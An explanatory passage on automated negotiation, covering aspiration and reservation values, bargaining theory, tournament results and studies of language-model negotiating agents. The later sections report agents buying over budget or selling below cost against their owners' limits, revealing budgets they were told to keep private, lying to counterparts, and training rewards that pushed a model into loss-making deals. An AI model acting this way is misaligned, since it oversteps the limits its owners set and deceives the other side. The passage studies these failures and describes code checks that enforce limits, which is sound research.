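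More time doesn't help these two agents if their values are fixed, and it may not help if the values fall. An agent that ties its concessions to the share of time used concedes more slowly when the deadline moves back. If A's value falls from 100 to 75 and B's from 100 to 80, their regions don't overlap under any deadline.

Florijn and colleagues note that walking away early is irrational when making offers doesn't lower an agent's payoff, since an agent that stays can still collect its reservation value at the end. Leaving makes sense if each round lowers the agent's payoff or if its alternative might disappear before the negotiation ends.

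### What an observer can tell

The record of a negotiation shows whether an agent walked away, but it often doesn't show which other cause prevented agreement. In each of the first three examples, top-down agents would propose a, j, b, i, c and g in the first six rounds if A opened. Someone who saw only these offers could not tell whether the agents needed two more rounds or had no possible deal.

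An observer who can inspect both programs can determine why the agents failed to agree. The observer first looks for a deal that beats both reservation values. If one exists, the observer compares the agents' final aspiration regions, and if these overlap, checks the record to see whether time ran out or an agent left. An observer who can only rerun the programs can give them more rounds with the same aspiration values, and then lower those values to the reservation values. If the agents still fail with ample time, there was probably no deal that beat both reservation values.

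The scores are no help, because a failed negotiation gives the same result whoever was stubborn. Baarslag and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, therefore measured how far each agent had moved. Their concession rate is 0 if an agent only ever proposed its favourite deal and 1 if it went all the way to the opponent's favourite. In between, it depends on m, the utility of the least attractive deal the agent proposed:

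concession rate = (best utility − m) / (best utility − utility of the opponent's favourite deal)

If A stops at d and B stops at f, A has conceded (100 − 75)/(100 − 10), or 28%, and B has conceded 22%. The measure counts only the deals an agent proposed, so it misses any worse deals the agent would have accepted.

### When an overlap is certain

Two agents' regions must overlap if they are large enough. Suppose A's region contains a fraction p of all deals and B's contains a fraction q. If no deal were in both regions, together they would contain a fraction p + q of all deals, which can't be more than 1. So if p + q exceeds 1, at least a fraction p + q − 1 of all deals is in both regions.

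If A aims for 60 and B for 55, A's region holds six of the ten deals and B's holds seven, so at least three deals must lie in both. If they aim for 75 and 80, each region holds only four deals, so the regions may not overlap. Regions can still overlap when their sizes add up to ten or less. For example, if A aims for 75 and B for 60, their shares of the deals are 0.4 and 0.6, and both regions contain d.

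An agent knows what share of the deals is in its own aspiration region, but not what share is in its opponent's. If both regions contain more than half of the deals, they must overlap. Exactly half doesn't guarantee this. In the example with ten deals, A's best five are a to e and B's best five are f to j, so the regions have no deal in common. With six deals each, both regions include d and f. A deal in both regions may still be below an agent's reservation value, so agents should leave out any such deals before counting.

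If two agents' aspiration regions each contain only their top 20% of deals, the regions are not guaranteed to overlap. When the agents' preferences are unrelated, each deal in one agent's region has a 20% chance of being in the other's, so on average the regions share 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all deals. In a domain of ten deals, that is an average of 0.4 shared deals, and there is a 62% chance that the regions share none. In a domain of 100, the average is four, and the chance of sharing none is below 1%. But if one agent's ranking is exactly the reverse of the other's, the regions never overlap, however many deals there are.

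Unrelated preferences are common in competitions because organisers often generate them at random. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) describes the 2022 competition, which used random utilities and domains of roughly 200 to 10,000 deals. Two agents that each accepted only their top fifth of deals would have had about 8 acceptable deals in common on average in the smallest domains and about 400 in the largest. Agents whose interests conflict more directly can't be so selective. Even among the cooperative households, an earlier version of the study by Chakraborty and colleagues attributed the failure of about 20% of sessions to incompatible partners.

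### Why sensible agents miss good deals

An agent that aims above its reservation value risks losing deals that would have benefited it. When valuations are private, taking this risk is often still the agent's best choice.

A seller and a buyer negotiate the price of a single object. The seller's cost c is the lowest price worth taking, and the buyer's value v is the highest price worth paying. Each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own number. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure in which both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade.

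If both named their true numbers, they would trade whenever v was above c, which is the case for half of all pairs. But a higher bid raises the price, so the buyer gains by bidding less than v, and the seller similarly gains by asking for more than c. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the two sides use these rules:

ask = ⅔c + ¼

bid = ⅔v + 1/12

The seller's asks are evenly spread between ¼ and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it gains v − b from each extra ask the bid now reaches, but it also pays half of the increase on every trade it would have made anyway, which are those with asks between ¼ and b. At the best bid, the gain and the loss balance, so v − b = ½(b − ¼). Solving for b gives the buyer's rule above.

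Under these rules, the bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least ¼. A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off. The ask and the bid work like aspiration values. Both fall within the zone of possible agreement, but the two aspiration regions don't overlap.

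The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least a quarter in (¾)²/2 = 9/32 of all pairs. So 28% of pairs trade, although 50% could gain from trading. The pairs that miss out are those with the least to gain, so trade still realises 27/32, or 84%, of the total possible gain.

### A limit on every procedure

Changing the rules can't remove this loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object is sold exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

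1. There is one seller, one buyer and one object that they can't divide.
2. The two valuations are independent. Each can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
3. Each side knows its own valuation but only the probabilities of the other's.
4. Both are risk-neutral, and each one's utility is simply its money plus the value of the object if it has it.
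5. Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its valuation, and no outsider contributes money.

The theorem covers alternating offers with any deadline, as well as procedures not yet invented. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved it using the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, one can imagine a broker who asks both sides for their valuations in confidence and then does what they would have done in that equilibrium. If one side could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by behaving differently in the original procedure, so the original behavior was not an equilibrium. The proof therefore only needs to consider brokers to whom both sides want to tell the truth.

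Such a broker can bring about every worthwhile trade, but only at a loss. Whenever v is above c, the broker could charge the buyer c and pay the seller v. Neither side then has a reason to lie, because its report affects whether they trade but not the price it pays or receives. The broker loses v − c on each trade. In the uniform example, the loss averages 1/6 over all pairs, which is the entire gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

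The table compares several procedures in the uniform example.

| Procedure | Pairs that trade | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides name their true numbers (not an equilibrium) | 50% | 100% |
| Both shade their prices and split the difference | 28% | 84% |
| The seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer | 25% | 75% |
| The price is ½, and either side may refuse | 25% | 75% |
| A broker maximises its own profit | 12.5% | 50% |

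In equilibrium, splitting the difference does best among the procedures, and according to Myerson and Satterthwaite no procedure could beat its 84%. The broker that wants a profit does worst, because it arranges a trade only if v exceeds c by at least a half.

The result depends on its conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A price of 2 is then fully efficient, because the only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, who both accept it, and the other types refuse. But if every valuation in between has even a small probability, no procedure is fully efficient. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, changed the condition on utility instead. They assumed that people value the object more as they get richer, and found that efficient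 trade is possible if private information doesn't affect their utilities too strongly.

*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can secure at least half of the possible gains from trade, despite private information, if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. A fixed price also gives neither side a reason to exaggerate, which makes it attractive when the designer knows roughly where the two medians lie.

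The theorem is about agents that each do the best they can for themselves. Two top-down agents that set their aspiration values equal to their reservation values would find every worthwhile trade, given enough rounds. But either designer could then gain by raising their own agent's aspiration value. A cooperative can prevent this by writing the program for all its members, but there is usually no way to prevent it in a market where everyone brings their own agent.

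### When both sides tie their hands

Some bargainers deliberately give up the freedom to concede. Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), saw this as a way to make the other side give in. A union leader might publicly promise the members a certain wage, so that settling for less would be humiliating. If the employer has made a similar promise to shareholders, the talks can fail even though both sides would have preferred a compromise.

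Vincent Crawford showed in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) that rational bargainers may knowingly risk failing to agree. In his model, they decide whether to attempt a commitment before they learn how much they would lose by backing down.

A simplified version shows why they might try. Two agents, A and B, divide a pie of size 1, and each can try to commit itself to a share of 0.8. Each attempt succeeds half the time. If only one succeeds, the other agent settles for 0.2. If neither does, they split the pie equally, and if both do, they get nothing. A's average share is as follows.

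| | B tries to commit | B doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| A tries to commit | 0.375 | 0.65 |
| A doesn't try | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Each agent does better by trying, whatever the other does. So both try, a quarter of their negotiations fail, and each averages 0.375 instead of the 0.5 they would get if neither tried. This depends on the attempts being uncertain. If they always succeeded, A would do better to give way when B tried, because it would get 0.2 instead of nothing.

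The fixed cutoffs of 75 and 80 in the ten-deal domain are incompatible commitments. Because they are private, they carry the risk of failure without putting any pressure on the other agent.

### Refusing now to get more later

An agent that meets the same opponent repeatedly may gain by refusing deals that beat its reservation value. Suppose B offers g, which gives A a gain of 20, in every negotiation, but will switch to f, which gives A a gain of 35, once A has refused g in three of them. Over n negotiations, A gains 20n by always accepting g and 35(n − 3) by holding out for f. Holding out is better if there are more than seven negotiations. If there is only a 50% chance that B will switch, and A goes back to accepting g if B doesn't, holding out has the higher expected gain only if there are more than eleven negotiations.

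For this to work, B has to recognise A and learn from past refusals, which many tournaments don't allow. Renting reports that the first three editions of ANAC treated every negotiation as independent. In 2013, agents could store information between negotiations, but their opponents were anonymous. In 2022, each agent knew its opponent's name and met it 50 times, with a new random domain each time. Of the 19 agents, 11 changed their behavior based on earlier meetings, and the agents that learned had clearly higher average scores than the others. Experience with an opponent is therefore useful, but these results don't show that the successful agents used refusals to influence anyone.

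Holding out also fails if B is holding out for the same reason, since both then lose in one negotiation after another. Near the end of a series, A has too little time left to recover what it gives up by refusing, and B has less reason to give in if it knows this. B may also find someone else to deal with. The households, for example, learned to prefer partners with whom they had reached good agreements, so a household that kept refusing its neighbours could have received fewer offers.

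### Agreement rates in tournaments

A high agreement rate isn't a sign of skill, because an agent that accepts anything can reach agreement every time. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) gives figures for two agents in a tournament modelled on ANAC.

| Agent | Negotiations that ended in agreement | Average utility | Opponents' average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomCounterOfferParty | 100% | 0.440 | 0.957 |
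| AgentH | 90.4% | 0.518 | 0.801 |

AgentH failed in almost one negotiation in ten but still did better for itself than RandomCounterOfferParty. Its agreements were worth 0.573 to it on average, 30% more than RandomCounterOfferParty's. If failures count as zero, about 11% more would have been enough to make up for them. With a reservation value above zero, AgentH would have lost less by failing, and its lead would have been larger. But RandomCounterOfferParty's negotiations produced more for the two sides together, 1.398 compared with 1.319, so someone who cared about both sides would prefer that agent.

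Average utility can be just as misleading without the agreement rate. The 2011 competition included a scenario called Nice or Die, with only three possible deals. Two gave one side a utility of 1 and the other 0.16, and the third gave each side 0.3. The agent IAMhaggler2011 averaged 0.300 there. It could have earned this by settling on the equal deal every time, or by getting its favourite deal in 30% of its negotiations and reaching no agreement in the rest. Only the first record would suit an owner who needed a deal every time.

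Another finalist, ValueModelAgent, never accepted a deal worth less than 0.7. In Nice or Die, it would therefore accept only its favourite deal, which was worth 0.16 to the opponent. Its average score there was 0.137, lower than the value of even the worst deal. Unless delays reduced its scores, it must have failed to reach agreement in at least 14% of those negotiations. In the Energy scenario, where the two sides' interests were also strongly opposed, it scored 0.037, while the best agent scored 0.682. Its high minimum probably explains both low scores.

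The same agent had the best score of all the finalists in the grocery scenario and came third out of 18 in the qualifying round, but it finished last of eight in the final. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* suggests that the finalists were tougher opponents because the weaker agents had dropped out, though the scenarios also changed. An agent's agreement rate therefore depends on its opponents and domains as well as on the agent itself, and it can fall sharply when the opponents or domains change.

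HardHeaded, which won the final, adjusted more to its opponents. It conceded 4% of the way against an opponent that steadily conceded, and 62% against one that never moved. For TheNegotiator, the figures were 7% and 100%. TheNegotiator also estimated how many moves it had left so that it could accept an offer before the deadline.

An agreement rate also needs to be compared with the share of negotiations in which a worthwhile deal existed. In ANL 2022, the main league of that year's competition, both agents got zero if they failed to agree, so almost any deal was better than none. In the buyer and seller example, half of the pairs have nothing to gain from trading. The largest total gain that self-interested traders can achieve there comes with an agreement rate of 28%, which would look poor in a tournament. A rate above 50% would mean that some traders were agreeing to deals that left them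 worse off.

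## Language models as negotiators with a limit to keep

The proof that agreements fall in the overlap assumes that each agent checks every deal against a number before proposing or accepting it. An agent built on a language model often makes no such check. Its owner puts an instruction in the model's prompt, such as "pay at most $500 for this phone". This defines an aspiration region of all prices up to $500, but nothing in the program stops the model from offering or accepting $600. The model may also misjudge what its owner wants apart from a low price.

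### Nine models with a budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over cars, electronics and real estate. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's prompt gave a budget and told the agent to reject any price above it. The seller's prompt prohibited selling below the wholesale cost. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over 50 products with five budgets each, for a total of 20,250 negotiations of up to 30 rounds. The budgets ranged from 120% of the retail price to 80% of the wholesale cost, so no price could satisfy both prompts at the lowest budget.

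| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The weakest models went over budget most often, but skill at bargaining didn't guarantee that a model would stay within its limit. OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices overall and still overspent about five times as often as DeepSeek-V3. All the over-budget purchases happened under the three tighter budgets, so the averages understate the risk for an owner with little to spend.

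Even a rate of 2% is high for an agent that shops regularly. If GPT-4.1 made 100 purchases under similar conditions and its errors were independent, it would have an 89% chance of going over budget at least once.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article about the study, describes one such purchase. A buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. If $500 was one of the study's five budgets, it was at or below the seller's cost. The seller then could not have made a profit at any price within the budget, so the agent should almost certainly have walked away.

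### When the limit becomes the target

A buyer's budget is its reservation value expressed as a price, and a sensible buyer aims to pay much less. Zhu and colleagues found that language-model buyers with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it, although the prompt told them to get the lowest price possible. These buyers treated the reservation value as if it were the aspiration value.

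The average discount varied by almost nine percentage points across buyer budgets. Part of this gap would appear even if the agents always bargained equally hard, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But tight budgets can't explain why some buyers with budgets above the retail price paid more than that price.

In the transcripts the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the budget. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller then based its price on that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way.

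Some buyers also failed to walk away after the seller had named its minimum price, and kept asking for a lower one until the 30 rounds ran out. This was most common among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. A buyer loses no money by refusing when no worthwhile deal exists, so these failures only wasted computation.

### Binding offers kept apart from talk

In ordinary conversation, it can be hard to tell whether a price is an offer or a passing remark. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to read each exchange, extract the latest price and decide whether the buyer had accepted it. Some of the violations they counted may therefore be GPT-4o's misreadings.

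In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving the agents separate commands for making an offer, answering one, sending a message and leaving. Only the first two could create a deal. The seller posted an opening price, and the agents then took turns for up to ten rounds. Each agent's prompt contained its private limit, a formula for its utility, advice on bargaining and a mandatory procedure for checking a price before acting on it.

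Five models (o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) each played both buyer and seller, giving 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 items, which made 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the items, the buyer's limit was at least as high as the seller's, so a worthwhile deal existed. For the other 200, the buyer's limit was lower, so the right outcome was no deal.

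When a worthwhile deal existed, every model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. When none existed, buyers did so in at most 0.4% of negotiations, but sellers' rates ranged from zero for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1.

The published rates imply that sellers sold below cost 55 times in the 5,000 negotiations where no worthwhile deal existed, and o3 was the buyer in 50 of those sales. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below cost in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Neither sold below cost to any other buyer, so a test without o3 would have missed the problem in both models.

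The buyers in this study kept to their limits better than those in Zhu and colleagues' study. o3 broke its limit at a rate of 0.1% when no worthwhile deal existed, compared with 2.73% across all budgets in the earlier study. Separate commands and a mandatory check probably helped, but the products, prompts and opponents also differed. GPT-4.1 showed no such improvement as a seller.

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports Yale's December 2026 announcement of a study of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The announcement doesn't name the researchers or the models, but the figures match this paper from April, and most of its authors work at Yale. The two are almost certainly the same study, so the announcement adds no new evidence.

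### Opening high and then giving way

About 6% of the negotiations in which a worthwhile deal was possible ended without one. The table shows how often each model reached a deal when one was possible, and what share of the available gain it got from those deals. The available gain is the difference between the two limits, so a seller with a cost of $100 that sells for $160 to a buyer with a limit of $200 gets 60%.

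| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round on average, more than any other seller. With a cost of $100, it would open at $304 and then ask for $192, $141 and $119. Its second price was roughly the same as the other sellers' opening prices. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, because a seller that lowers its price in steps can charge a determined buyer less than an accommodating one. The top-down agents in earlier sections behave similarly when they start from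 their favourite deal.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. In each round, it gave up 67% of the gap between its last bid and its limit, so with a limit of $200 and a first bid of $100, it would next bid $167 and then $189. Despite these concessions, it closed the fewest deals, possibly because it soon had almost nothing left to concede and walked away while the seller could still have lowered its price.

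o3's results don't disprove the trade-off between good deals and frequent ones, because that trade-off concerns what happens when one agent changes its minimum and everything else stays the same. The five models differ in many ways, and o3 may be better at judging when to give in. To find out whether the high opening price caused its success, researchers would have to tell the same model to open at different prices.

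Sellers also had an advantage because they named the first price. When o3 played against itself, the seller got 68% of the gain, but two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split it almost equally. The worst result for a buyer was 12%, in the pairing of Gemini 2.5 Flash against o3, so a buyer can keep perfectly to its limit and still miss most of the possible gain.

Zhu and colleagues measured this disadvantage in money, using 39 cases in which all the pairings they compared reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more than buyers who also used DeepSeek-R1. When it was the buyer, sellers with a weaker agent received 7% to 14% less than sellers who also used it. The paper's table shows the 14% as a fall in price, although Stanford HAI describes it as lost profit. Since the seller's costs stay the same, profit would fall by a larger percentage.

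### Training a model to hold out or to close

Bergemann and colleagues also tried to improve two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then learned by trial and error, negotiating against GPT-4.1 and receiving a reward for each negotiation.

Imitation made the models hold out for more. It roughly doubled their share of the gain in most cases, but they usually made fewer deals. Against GPT-4.1, the larger model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97% to 49%. Before imitation, it got 39% of the gain per deal, or 38% on average when failures count as zero. Afterward, its share per deal was at most 68% in any price range, so its average can't have been above 34%, which left it worse off overall. The smaller model did benefit as a buyer, with its average share of the available gain rising from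 12% to 28%. It had negotiated so poorly at first that imitation raised both its share per deal and its number of deals.

The second stage undid most of this. As a seller, the larger model again reached a deal in 99% of negotiations and captured 40% of the gain. The smaller model also went back to selling below cost when no worthwhile deal existed. Against GPT-4.1, it did so in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after the second stage. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, its rate ended at 6.5%, higher than before training. The larger model's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

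Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward. A profitable deal earned up to 1 point, depending on the agent's share of the gain, while walking away and closing at a loss both earned 0. The agent therefore had nothing to lose by closing a deal. Another part of the reward penalised accepting a deal worse than one the agent had already refused, which de Jonge would call inconsistent, but a consistent agent can still sell below cost. The researchers suggest an explicit penalty for breaking the limit. If a loss earned −1, for example, walking away would score higher than accepting one.

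### Business students and written instructions

Price haggling tests only part of negotiation. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used cases from a business-school course, several of which involve more than one issue. They started with 326 models and kept only those that could walk away when no worthwhile deal existed and complete a job negotiation without going below their reservation values. After adding some newer models, they had 13. Because of this screening, their results can't show how often language models in general break their limits.

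In the job negotiation, 23 pairs of students achieved on average 87% of the largest possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%, and two of Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 75%. The researchers added a program that prompted each model to track the other side's preferences and plan each round. This raised Opus to 90% and Flash to 86% but hardly changed GPT-5. When students negotiated directly with models, GPT-5 matched or outperformed them, even though the students had a semester of negotiation training.

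The same models often lied, at rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that can write free text can state a false minimum, while one limited to making offers can at most give a misleading impression of its minimum. When free text is allowed, an agent therefore shouldn't lower its aspiration value just because the other side has announced a final price.

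An agent's tone can also affect its results. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then took part in over 180,000 negotiations, from simple sales to contracts with several issues. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warmer agents achieved better outcomes. An agent can be friendly in its messages and still concede slowly on price, so this finding is consistent with the poor results of the accommodating buyer.

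The evidence is less clear on how much the written instructions matter. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, and the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Who had written an agent's instructions often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Both findings may be right, because the answer depends on how much the models and the instructions differ. If one person forgets to mention a limit and another states it clearly, the instructions could easily matter more than the choice of model.

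### Letting code enforce the limit

A designer can let the model do the talking and have ordinary code approve every commitment. It could work like this:

1. The code stores the owner's utility for every deal, the reservation value and a rule for the aspiration value.
2. To make an offer, the model fills in a form with a value for every issue. The code calculates the utility and sends the offer only if the deal is in the aspiration region.
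3. To accept an offer, the model asks the code, which applies the same test.
4. Messages can contain arguments and questions, but they never bind the owner.

Bergemann and colleagues' environment already has most of these parts, including separate commands and an automatic calculation of each side's utility. It counts violations but doesn't block them. If it had blocked them, the 55 sales below cost would have failed, and those sellers would have ended with nothing instead of a loss. Pressure from o3 would have made no difference, because the block would have depended only on a comparison between two numbers.

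Such a check on both sides would keep even unreliable agents within their regions, so every agreement would again lie in the overlap. But the model must not be able to edit the stored limit. Otherwise, a persuasive opponent could get past the check by first talking the model into raising its budget.

The form also has to cover everything of value. The offer command in Bergemann and colleagues' study includes a field for a side offer, and the prompt encourages agents to explore bonuses and bundles. Suppose a seller with a cost of $100 agrees to a price of $110 and adds free delivery that costs $20. This deal would pass a check on the price alone, although the seller loses $10.

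A check on commitments doesn't stop the model from revealing the budget in a message. The seller can then ask for exactly that amount, and the code will approve the price because it is within the limit. The simplest protection is to keep the budget out of the prompt, because the model can't disclose a number it never received. It may still learn something about the limit from the offers the code rejects.

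Enforcing the reservation value prevents losses but doesn't make a model negotiate well. In the pairing where Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 12% of the gain against o3, nearly every deal was already within both limits, so the check would have changed almost nothing. The code could instead enforce a higher aspiration value that falls with time, such as one of the concession curves described earlier. This would stop the model from accepting the first price within its limit, but would bring back the usual risk of aiming too high and getting no deal.

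If the code blocks forbidden deals, a model that keeps proposing them may run out of turns, particularly in a negotiation of ten rounds. The code could instead give the model a short list of allowed deals. The model would then choose which one to propose and how to argue for it, and the code would do the arithmetic.

Researchers could measure the benefit by running the same pairings with and without the check and comparing losses, deal rates and shares of the gain. They would have to include opponents as forceful as o3, since milder ones caused almost no violations for the check to prevent.

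### When the stored preferences are wrong

The code is only as accurate as the utilities it stores. Suppose A's aspiration value is 60, and A's program stores a utility of 75 for deal d, which A's owner would value at 40. The code approves d, and the owner ends up with a deal she would have refused. If the program stores 45 for deal g, which she would value at 70, the code blocks a deal she would have liked. Every agreement still lies in the overlap of the two stored regions, but it may lie outside the region A's owner would have drawn.

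When the negotiation is only about price, the owner can state a limit. When it covers several issues or a choice of different goods, someone has to turn the owner's preferences into numbers. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked people to describe in their own words what they wanted from various roles, used a language model to convert the descriptions into utilities, and then assigned the roles by applying conventional procedures to those utilities. They conclude that the model can elicit preferences effectively, so it might be suitable for the first step of the check.

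Project Swap shows how much an agent can miss about a person's preferences in a short conversation. Employees in six of Anthropic's offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then traded books on each employee's behalf. The employees also ranked ten books, and their rankings agreed with the agents' on 61% of pairs of books.

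The agents put about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of ten books in the right order. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would get 22 or 23. Treating the agent's and the owner's scores as two correlated bell curves gives an estimate of the effect on an aspiration region. If the region contains the agent's five highest-ranked books, only about three of them would be among the owner's top five, so an agent that followed its region perfectly would still accept a book from the owner's bottom half about four times in ten.

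The agents traded well with the information they had. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mostly to what the agents didn't know about their owners, and checking offers can't supply that information. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, *Project Deal*, Claude asked people what they wanted to sell and at what price before the agents began to trade. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100. An asking price gives the agent a limit for one item but doesn't help it choose between two books the owner hasn't read.

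Longer interviews should help, and so should asking the owner to confirm an unusual or expensive deal before the agent accepts it, though the offer may expire before the owner replies. If the owner will answer only a few questions, questions about deals near the cutoff are the most useful. For example, with an aspiration value of 60, ranking a and b in the wrong order leaves A's region unchanged, while a small error in the value of f removes the Nash solution from it.
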